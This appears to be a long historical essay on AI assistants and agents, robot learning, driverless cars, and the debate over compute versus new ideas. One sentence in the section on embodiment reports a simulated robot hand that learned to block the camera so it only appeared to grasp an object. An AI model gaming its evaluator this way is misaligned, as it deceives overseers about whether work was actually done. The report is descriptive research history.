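OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model trained further on human demonstrations and preferences, on 30 November 2022. At launch it could discuss immigration law or plan a wedding, which Alexa still could not do eight years after its release, but it could not book a restaurant table. In March 2023 OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services, and the restaurant-booking company OpenTable was among the first.

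To connect a language model to a booking service, a developer describes the service in ordinary words and lists its inputs, instead of defining an intent. The model receives this description along with the conversation and writes a line such as reserve(party_size=4, time="19:00"). Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to continue the conversation. If 7:00 is full, the model can offer 7:30. If the user mentions their sister's train, the model can check a timetable first, even if nobody planned for that combination. When a service has no such connection, a newer model can use its website as a person would. Each service still needs some engineering, but the model can already interpret the request.

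Companies then had to rebuild the older assistants. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, which runs on its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude, and a year later opened it to everyone in the United States. Replacing the old system was slow partly because the new one had to be as dependable as scripted software, which sets off an alarm every time. Prasad told the Financial Times in January 2025 that made-up answers had to be "close to zero". Apple promised a more capable Siri in June 2024, postponed it in March 2025, and announced in January 2026 that the new version would be based on Google's Gemini models.

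### Muse and Dots

On 8 September 2026, Meta, formerly Facebook, launched Muse, a personal agent similar to M that can book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and pay. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) explains that each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine and keeps working after the user closes the app. A separate system called Sentinel sits between the agent and the internet. It allows low-risk steps and asks the user before anything consequential.

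OpenAI launched its rival, Dots, three weeks later. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices, unprompted, that a television the user bought recently has dropped in price by $300. It checks the shop's price-match policy but waits for approval before starting a refund request. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet also need approval, and users can stop or redirect background work. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that the journalist Casey Newton's Dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and helped with an insurance form by finding his lease and researching city websites.

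Reviewers' results have been mixed. In October, Wright (2026, *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel*) gave Muse almost the same request as the one traced above, asking for a reasonably priced restaurant in Midtown Manhattan with a table for two at six. Muse booked one and put it in his calendar, but its prices were well above his budget. Muse then failed to book his flights, partly because United Airlines bars bots from its website. Radochia (2026, *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*) found both agents good at searching eBay and catching missed emails, but would not trust Muse to complete a hotel booking. Ortiz, who describes herself as sceptical of agents, was amazed by what her Dot flagged without instructions.

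*LifeVal* is OpenAI's own benchmark of everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026) gives average scores on its 169 tasks of 49.3% for GPT-5.2, 80.0% for GPT-5.6 and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 is large, but OpenAI has not published the full task list or the grading method, so outsiders cannot use the benchmark to compare other companies' agents.

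Meta's Muse agent has gained users quickly. Over 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Account numbers are a weak sign of use, however. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, a few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week.

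Cost limited Dots at first, as it had limited M, but the expense was computing rather than staff. OpenAI initially offered Dots to individuals only on its $100-a-month plan, then extended them to the $20 plan on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, by the company's figures, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol model does demanding everyday tasks for about a seventh of what GPT-6 Astra costs, a reduction that would not have been possible with M's human staff.

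Some of the remaining obstacles have little to do with how intelligent the assistants are. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from its shop. British restaurants have had trouble with automated booking requests by phone and online, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026), although there are no industry-wide figures.

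### Product and pathway

The vision of 2015 and 2016 has held up well as a forecast of a product, though it was about a decade early. Marcus's list of what M could do would also describe Muse. Conversation has not replaced apps, since the new agents spend much of their time operating other companies' apps and websites. Hassabis came closest on timing and on the reason. He said that learning would have to replace templates, and ChatGPT appeared six years and eight months later.

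The pathway claim reversed cause and effect. Useful assistants followed from models that had gained general ability from text people had written for one another, whereas the earlier assistants, despite hundreds of millions of users, did not develop into general AI. Users' data became valuable once a generally able model existed. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, largely on requests that customers had typed into its earlier models, and human workers wrote or ranked the answers, much as M's staff had done. Muse and Dots may now test the claim better than Alexa could, because an agent that spends weeks on a refund or a flat search leaves a record of the whole task and of whether it worked.

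## Robots and self-driving vehicles

The assistants of the 2010s worked only with words and other companies' software. Some researchers doubted that a machine with no contact with the physical world could ever become generally intelligent. Others simply wanted useful robots, and carmakers wanted driverless cars. Robots improved slowly for most of the following decade and then quickly in the autumn of 2026, so any verdict on this pathway could soon be out of date.

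### The case for a body

Researchers call knowledge "grounded" when it comes from sensing and acting, as when a robot learns how heavy and slippery a cup is by picking it up. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued since the 1980s that intelligence should be built up from simple machines that sense and act, because "the world is its own best model".

Cheating is also harder in the real world than in a simulation. Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics team, complained in *What could make AI conscious?*, a 2021 episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent, that for years researchers had made simulated humanoids walk with methods that failed in the real world. Still, a robot can cheat at a physical task, because the reward depends on what a camera or a person observes. In OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 work on human preferences, a simulated robot hand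 learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Learned control also seemed likely to replace a lot of programming, because engineers wrote and tuned separate code for almost every job a robot did. An algorithm that could learn to wash dishes, fold clothes and open doors would have to be fairly general, so it might learn other things too.

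In arguing for its household robot in 2016, OpenAI called robotics a test bed. This is a weaker claim than saying that a machine can get some knowledge only through a body. The stronger claim would mean that a laboratory aiming for general AI has to work on robots eventually, whereas a laboratory that uses robots only as a test bed can drop them when it finds a better one.

### Learning to grasp

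Conventional robot programs used separate stages to locate an object in the camera image, plan a path to it, and turn the path into motor commands. Errors in one stage carried over to the next. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2016), Levine, Finn and colleagues at Berkeley replaced these stages with a single network. It had about 92,000 weights and computed the turning force for each motor from the camera image and the joint positions.

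Learning this by trial and error alone would have taken far too long, so the Berkeley group split the problem. A simpler algorithm, given the object's exact position during training, first found good movements from a few starting points. Supervised learning then trained the network to produce the same movements from the camera picture. The robot could screw a cap onto a bottle and hang a coat hanger on a rail, but each skill needed its own training.

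Google tried to get more data by pooling the attempts of several robots. Over two months in 2015 and 2016, between 6 and 14 arms made about 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins. Nobody had to label the attempts, because each robot could check whether its gripper was holding something. The network learned to estimate the probability that a proposed movement would end in a successful grasp. A robot then compared many movements, began the one most likely to succeed, looked again and corrected itself. It failed on about 18% of grasps, roughly half the failure rate of a version that did not look again. This was a good result for 2016, although the robots had learned only one skill from the 800,000 attempts.

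Simulation makes practice cheap. The trouble is that a controller may come to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong, such as how much friction there is between a finger and a block. Researchers therefore trained in many simulations at once, with random changes to friction, weight, lighting, colours and delays. If ξ stands for one random setting and R for the total reward, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

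E_ξ [R(θ, ξ)]

the average reward over all the settings. No single simulation has to be accurate. The real world only has to fall somewhere within the range of variation. Josh Tobin and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2017 that a network trained entirely on pictures with random, unrealistic textures could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI applied this method to a five-fingered hand with 24 joints, using the reinforcement-learning software it had built for Dota 2. In 2018 the hand learned to turn a block in its palm until the requested side faced the right way. Training took about 50 hours and covered about 100 years of simulated experience. The real hand made a median of 13 turns in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. When OpenAI trained a controller without the random changes, the median was zero.

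In October 2019, OpenAI reported that its robot hand could solve a Rubik's cube. This time, the range of random changes in the simulation widened automatically whenever the controller performed well, and training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the network only carried out the moves. The hand solved the cube in 60% of trials when the scramble needed 15 rotations, and in 20% when it needed 26, the most any scramble can need. Each percentage is rough because it comes from ten trials.

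The hand kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, although its training in simulation had included neither condition. So the method transferred skills from simulation to reality, which many roboticists had doubted was possible. But the hand needed 13,000 years of practice to handle one toy, more than a quarter of the practice that OpenAI Five needed for Dota 2.

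### Why OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI shut down its robotics programme in October 2020, according to *Boston Robotics*, a page of the newsletter *The Batch*. The public learned of the closure the following July from a podcast interview with Zaremba. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reported the interview to the robotics industry.

Zaremba gave lack of data as the main reason. He told Gradient Dissent that when OpenAI set up the team, it expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data the robots generated themselves. By 2021 he believed that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and robotics had nothing comparable to the text that GPT-3 had learned from. He still believed in the team's approach and said that a robotics company should have continued with it, but that it made more sense for a company aiming for AGI to work where data was plentiful.

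He saw two ways forward. One was a very powerful video model, though it might be too large to control a robot in real time. The other was to hire people to operate robots by remote control, record a million examples of the robots doing tasks, and train on those with supervised learning. He thought researchers were so excited about reinforcement learning that they neglected this simpler method.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) also suggested that month that a general system that understood game controllers and camera feeds might quickly learn to operate a robot remotely. OpenAI's work on language and code could then eventually lead it back to robotics. This suggestion and Zaremba's advice about recorded examples were much better forecasts than OpenAI's internal claim in 2017 that robotics would soon be solved.

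### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose clearing up after dinner takes 100 actions, and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If failures are independent and any one of them spoils the job, the robot finishes with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To finish a task of 100 actions nine times out of ten, a robot would need to get each action right about 99.9% of the time. Errors also added up for OpenAI's robot hand, whose 20% success rate on Rubik's cubes that took 26 rotations corresponds to about 94% for each rotation.

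Like LeCun's formula for language models, the calculation doesn't account for correcting mistakes. If the robot can retry a failed action once, with the same odds, it fails at that action once in 10,000 times, and its chance of finishing the job rises to about 99%. But some physical mistakes can't be undone. A robot can pick up a sock it dropped, but it can't undo breaking a glass, and a car can't undo hitting a cyclist.

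Early results with self-driving cars sounded better than they were. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), by Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia, described a network trained on about 72 hours of human driving to steer from camera images. They reported that the car drove itself 98% of the time, but they counted each human intervention as six seconds, so a person had to take over about once every five minutes.

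Proving that a car is safe takes longer still. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death:

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A developer can find out in an afternoon whether a new chess program is stronger than the old one. Testing self-driving cars takes much longer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

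### Driverless cars: the dates and the record

Carmakers and start-ups gave dates anyway, and most of the dates fell between 2017 and 2021.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nissan, August 2013: several affordable self-driving models on sale by 2020 | Nissan had none on sale in 2020 |
| Chris Urmson of Google, March 2015: his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
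| Ford, August 2016: cars without steering wheels or pedals in taxi service in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in October 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016: most of its rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none were in 2021 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016: a drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch on the controls by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive; it opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
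| General Motors, November 2017: robotaxis at scale in several dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise carried its first paying driverless passengers in San Francisco in June 2022, lost its permit after an accident in October 2023, and lost its funding in December 2024 |

Every date was too early, but by very different amounts. Urmson's was about a year early if service in one suburban district counts, but his forecast has still not come true if it was about most eleven-year-olds. Amazon's Zoox began carrying passengers in cars without steering wheels in Las Vegas in September 2025, four years after Ford's date. Ford itself is at least five years late and has still not done so.

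Driverless taxis have since become an ordinary service in some places. Waymo had about 2,500 cars in November 2025, with roughly 1,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, 700 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 200 in Austin and 100 in Atlanta. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, and in February 2026, after opening in Miami, it reported more than 400,000 a week. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. For comparison, Lyft's human drivers were giving about 19 million rides a week at that time.

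By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The 127 million miles are less than half the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example, but serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to get good evidence about them.

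Forecasters in 2016 had seen cars handle ordinary traffic and assumed that the remaining problems would be solved just as quickly. By November 2017, within the forecast period, Waymo was running cars with no one at the wheel in a suburb of Phoenix. Most of the work over the next eight years was on handling unusual situations, getting permits, mapping and building a fleet. Self-driving cars also did not lead to general AI. Waymo's system drives very well but can't do anything else, and its cars still request advice from remote staff in ambiguous situations.

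### Vision-language-action models

Robots that handle objects improved by a different route, which began at Google. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) dates robotics' "GPT-3 moment" to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. RT-2 was a vision-language-action model, which is a language model that also takes in images and has learned to output robot movements.

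Google did this by writing every command to the arm as a string of eight whole numbers, so that it could train a language model on movements just as it would on text. One number was for whether to stop, three were for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its angle, and one for the opening of the gripper. Each movement number ran from 0 to 255, so if the hand can move up to 5 centimetres in either direction, raising a position number by one changes the movement by about 0.4 millimetres. The training data combined pictures and text from the web with about 130,000 demonstrations that people had recorded by steering 13 robots over 17 months.

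Google's earlier RT-1 had learned from the same demonstrations without the web data. When Google tested both on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-1 succeeded 32% of the time and RT-2 62%. RT-2 could also follow an instruction to move a banana to the sum of two plus one, though no demonstration had involved arithmetic. It did not learn any new ways of moving from the web data.

The largest RT-2 model also produced only one to three commands a second, too slow for folding a shirt. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, dealt with this in its 2024 model π0 by adding a component that generates a whole second of movement, made up of 50 commands, at once. The component starts with random noise and refines it into commands, much as a video generator refines noise into video. The company's next model, π0.5, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data. Only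 about 2.4% of the examples in its first stage of training came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from other robots, the web and spoken or written instructions.

### Homes and factories

In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoid robots, expecting several to require new kinds of hardware. He said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months* that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with only cameras and simple grippers. He had thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both without one, after people had steered them through each task hundreds of times.

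In July 2026, Google DeepMind extended its models from controlling robot arms to controlling whole robot bodies. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a humanoid called Apollo 2 that was asked to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf and walked to a table to fetch the can. The model controlling it, Gemini Robotics 2, learned from remote-controlled demonstrations, video and simulation, and could adapt to a new robot body in a few hours. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* reports that no model could yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training.

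Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, went into Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany that autumn. One model tracked the job's progress while another controlled Apollo 2's arms and hands as the robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) calls this a proof of concept. The 96% success rate is hard to interpret because Google didn't disclose the number of trials or the speed of the line, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. If the rate applies to each bracket, all ten brackets in a container would be placed correctly only about 66% of the time without corrections.

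Figure, a Californian company, has reported the longest factory trial. Over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, and Figure put their accuracy above 99% per shift. The robots did only this one job, though, and the variety of chores in a home is a problem for them. When the company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for a $20,000 household humanoid, it planned for human operators to take over remotely for any chore the robot couldn't do.

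### Language models at the controls

In 2026 general-purpose language models began to control robots without being converted into robot models. As in other computer work, they look at pictures, write code, run it and check the result. In September an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked the model to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the fifth attempt as astonishingly good.

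The best test so far is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published on 25 November 2026. Each model controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. It gets five practice attempts at a task and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It is then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

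GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

RoboColiseum, another simulated test, compared language models with specialised robot controllers in October. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the language models were far better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four language models did worse than a specialised controller called Paimon at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only when the instructions mentioned the handles. A model that could see its earlier actions put a block into a box in all four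 layouts tried. Without that history, it succeeded in two layouts, and in the others it held the block and repeated the same failed movement.

Anthropic had found much the same in tests earlier in the year. Language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

### Why robots lagged

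Hans Moravec offered the best-known explanation in 1988. He observed that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests but not a one-year-old at perception and movement, a contrast now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us although they are very complicated, while abstract reasoning is recent and perhaps not so hard.

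Moravec's paradox explains less than it seems to, even for the humanoid that can do sums on an abacus but can't load laundry. Machines learned to recognise objects in photographs well before they could write an essay, though vision is the older skill and should have been harder according to the paradox. Fitting a part onto a cart also takes perception and movement, and GPT-6.2 Astra did it every time. Clothes may be harder mainly because they have no fixed shape, so code that works once won't work the next time.

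A shortage of data fits the evidence better. Physical Intelligence needed only several hundred more demonstrations for the peanut butter task, not a new theory of movement. Text was already on the internet in 2018, but somebody has to record each robot demonstration. Scarcity doesn't explain everything, because the language models at the top of the latest rankings were presumably trained on far less robot data than the specialised controllers they beat.

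Hardware generally seems to have been a smaller obstacle. In 2008, researchers at Stanford filmed a robot tidying a living room while a person steered it by remote control, so the machinery for some housework existed before any of the forecasts. But a person steering a robot can compensate for its poor sense of touch, and a robot that works every day for years must also be durable and affordable.

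The remaining obstacle is reliability, which held back cars far more than a lack of data did. Waymo had millions of miles of recordings and still took years to expand. Figure's work at BMW suggests that developers can exceed 99% reliability when the task never changes. Nobody has published comparable results for a robot that does varied work in ordinary homes.

### Whether language models caused the speed-up

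Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures how sudden the recent change was. Playground, which evaluates robot models for a living, rates them against one another on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival:

odds = 10^(lead / 400)

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of about 800 points over π0 means its odds of beating π0 are about 100 to 1. The best system's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks since September 2026. Language models now hold the top two places. Dedicated robot models stayed on the slower trend, so the speedup came from the language models.

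Brooks had rejected the whole idea. "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," he said in an article quoted in the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*. Google's results with RT-2 are strong evidence against this. Google trained a network with 5 billion weights on the robot demonstrations alone, and it succeeded in about 9% of the tests with unfamiliar objects. When the same network was first pretrained on web pictures and text, it succeeded in about 42%. But Brooks was right about part of the problem, since RT-2 gained no new movements from its pretraining, and a much better model failed with the cooking pot three years later.

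The cause of the latest jump is less clear. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between skill at coding and skill with robots, as one would expect if a model controls a robot by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, and a measure of general intelligence accounts for hardly any of the difference. Playground suspects that the laboratories have been training their models specifically on robots. If so, robotics research inside companies that build language models contributed to the jump, and OpenAI's decision to leave robotics looks more like a postponement.

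So far, robots have gained general ability from language models but have contributed very little to it in return. General AI may still turn out to need something a body provides, such as the feel of wet glass or loose cloth. But language models have proved theorems and written large programs without it, which would be impossible under the strongest version of the argument for robots.

Even the leading systems are slow and expensive. In one test with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. Playground calculates that the best model would finish nine in ten within a year if progress continued at its pace since September, and about a quarter if it continued at the pace of the past two years. The faster trend is based on less than three months of results, and much of it depends on two models released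 eight days apart.

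## More computing or new ideas

Researchers on all of these routes argued about whether neural networks mainly needed to be larger or needed new ideas. Few people in 2017 held either view without qualification. The most detailed argument for more computing includes a list of missing ideas, and the best-known critics of neural networks still wanted to use them. The two sides disagreed about how researchers would find what was missing and whether people would have to build it in by hand.

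### Sutskever's email of July 2017

Ilya Sutskever changed his mind about computing in less than a year and a half. In February 2016 he told Elon Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked "key ideas". He said computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell, and he thought large clusters mattered less than talented people. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He gave the full argument on 12 July 2017, in an email to Musk and Greg Brockman that OpenAI has since published.

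Neural networks are among the oldest and simplest ideas in AI, Sutskever wrote, and they had worked as soon as computers were fast enough. Breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. Researchers lose track of longer experiments, and if an experiment takes less time, they use a bigger model. Hardware speed therefore determines which models researchers can try, and so which discoveries are possible. He compared computers to particle accelerators, because physicists need ideas too but can't find out how the universe works if their accelerator is too small.

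Large clusters had let companies run more experiments but not bigger ones, so universities could keep up. That was changing. Facebook had trained an image classifier on 256 graphics chips at once with almost no loss of efficiency, and Google had used about 100 times the usual amount of computing to search automatically for a better network design.

Sutskever still thought several ideas were missing. Researchers did not know how to make a system use one skill to learn another, such as going from counting to multiplying to word problems. They also did not know how to make it curious, train it to find underlying causes as a scientist does, or make it cope with situations unlike its training. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to run the experiments.

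He predicted that deep-learning hardware would become ten times faster every year for four to five years. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use so much computing that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in a competitive simulation with many agents, so AGI could arrive between 2023 and 2025. He estimated that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

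Sutskever also used the email to request up to $12 million to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which gave him a reason to present hardware as decisive and AGI as close.

### The claims for July 2020

Sutskever named four things that should happen within three years. On a strict reading, none of them happened in time.

| Claim | When it came true | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
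| Convincing chatbots | November 2022, with ChatGPT | +2 |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | September 2025 at the earliest | +5 |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | May 2026 | +6 |
| Robotics "completely solved" | Not by December 2026 | At least +6 |

The chatbot claim was the vaguest, and it might count as correct on a generous reading. In April 2020, Facebook asked people to compare short chats between two humans with chats between a human and its BlenderBot chatbot. People preferred the BlenderBot chats 49% of the time. Sutskever also expected that no program would pass the Turing test by then, and none had. In a five-minute version of the test in 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

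In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university programming teams, where the best human team solved 11. But two months earlier a human programmer had beaten OpenAI's entry in a ten-hour contest in Tokyo, so it was still doubtful that summer whether AI could "consistently" beat top human programmers.

A logic program had already proved a long-standing conjecture in 1996, solving an algebra problem from the 1930s. Sutskever presumably meant a system that learns. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Models had already solved less famous Erdős problems, but Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes this one as the first of historical significance. The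 mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

Sutskever forecast three years, but it took about five for chatbots, eight for contests and nine for the theorem. He was right about which abilities AI would acquire, except for robotics, but far too optimistic about the dates.

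His shorter-term predictions were no more accurate. In June 2017 he promised that within six months OpenAI's robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of balls in its palm. The hand didn't solve the cube until October 2019. In the July email he wrote that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples by the end of August. These are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, such as a defaced stop sign that it reads as a speed limit sign. Nobody has solved the problem yet. Gwern predicted in 2022 that the largest vision models would become robust without special effort, but later added that this remained unproven and that researchers had abandoned the question.

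People still disagree about whether AGI arrived by 2025, but Sutskever evidently did not think it had. In November, The Decoder (2025) reported his view that larger models would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing. Competition between agents, which he had expected to be the last step, contributed little to current models.

### The case for missing ideas

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) drew on cognitive science to argue that new ideas were needed. It observed that most neural networks learned patterns that predicted a label or a reward, while people also build models of how the world works and use them to explain what happened, imagine what might have happened and plan.

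Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between drifting ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's DQN practised for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as the professional tester, but scored less than 10% as much. A later version reached 96% of the tester's score, but the improved versions also needed hundreds of hours of practice, and one of them was still close to random play after two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then matched the tester's score within 20 minutes of practice.

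Lake and colleagues attributed this speed to what people know before they start playing. Babies of two months already expect objects to persist and not to pass through one another, so a new player sees floes and birds, while the network gets only pixels. People also understand others' aims, so someone who watches an expert avoid the birds can infer that birds are dangerous without dying first. And because people learn how the game works, they can immediately pursue a new goal, such as finishing as close as possible to 300 points or beating a friend by only a little, whereas DQN would need retraining for each.

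Neural networks could imitate some of this knowledge after training on a great many examples. A system from Facebook became about as good as people at judging whether a tower of blocks would fall, but it needed 100,000 to 200,000 examples and could answer only that question, for towers of two to four blocks. A person can also work out what would happen if one block were made of lead, or if someone glued two together.

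A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, since people come to Frostbite with years of experience and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. They took no position on whether a machine should be built with such knowledge or learn it, so a network's success in learning it from data would not contradict their argument, though they doubted that prediction alone would be enough.

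Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that deep learning could not represent causes, would have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling", and had no obvious way to make logical inferences. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he listed ten limits, including a need for huge amounts of data, poor transfer, and trouble inferring what a text leaves unsaid. He argued that many of these limits arise because networks do well on cases that fall between their training examples but badly on cases outside them.

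An experiment he had done in 1997 shows the fault. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. They copied many new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones. For instance, they turned 15 (1111 in binary) into 14 (1110). The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks learned to make the last output 0 every time. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy the input, which works for any number.

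Networks twenty years later had similar problems. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. A successor to DQN that had mastered Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height.

Marcus wanted to combine neural networks, which are good at perception, with symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to variables. A rule such as f = ma gives the right answer even for numbers nobody has tried before. He saw little hope in learning from unlabelled video, because the resulting systems would still need a lot of data and would lack explicit variables. Geoffrey Hinton also had doubts, saying in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of the standard training method, which he had helped to develop.

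Sutskever and his critics listed nearly the same missing abilities: transfer, causal understanding and coping with the unfamiliar. Sutskever expected experiments on faster computers to produce them, while Marcus expected that researchers would have to build in some of the machinery.

### Growth in computing and in efficiency

Sutskever's forecast of tenfold growth a year had some basis. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI calculated that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and late 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or about 11-fold a year. But much of that growth came from using more chips, and Sutskever's forecast was about the speed of the hardware itself. Nvidia's leading chip of 2016 could do 21 trillion half-precision calculations a second, and its successor of 2020, still the fastest in mid-2022, could do 312 trillion. That is an increase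 of about 15-fold, whereas growing tenfold a year for four to five years would have meant an increase of 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold.

The computing used in training runs also began to grow more slowly. GPT-3 used only about twice as much in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program, did in 2017. If the old trend had continued, GPT-3 would have used about 500 times as much. Since GPT-3, training computing has grown roughly fourfold a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 1,600 times as much computing to train as GPT-3.

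Better methods made each calculation go further. By 2019 developers needed 44 times less computing to match the famous ImageNet result of 2012, according to an OpenAI analysis. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain each year, and with the growth in computing this gives

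4 × 2.8 ≈ 11

Language models improved roughly as if computing had grown tenfold a year. New ideas accounted for a little over two-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply.

The division between more computing and new ideas may be too neat. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they tested on small networks, together with others from the literature, explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the gain they could account for came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, and that advantage grows with the amount of computing. A laboratory with small computers would therefore have had little reason to prefer the transformer, which strongly supports Sutskever's comparison with particle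 accelerators.

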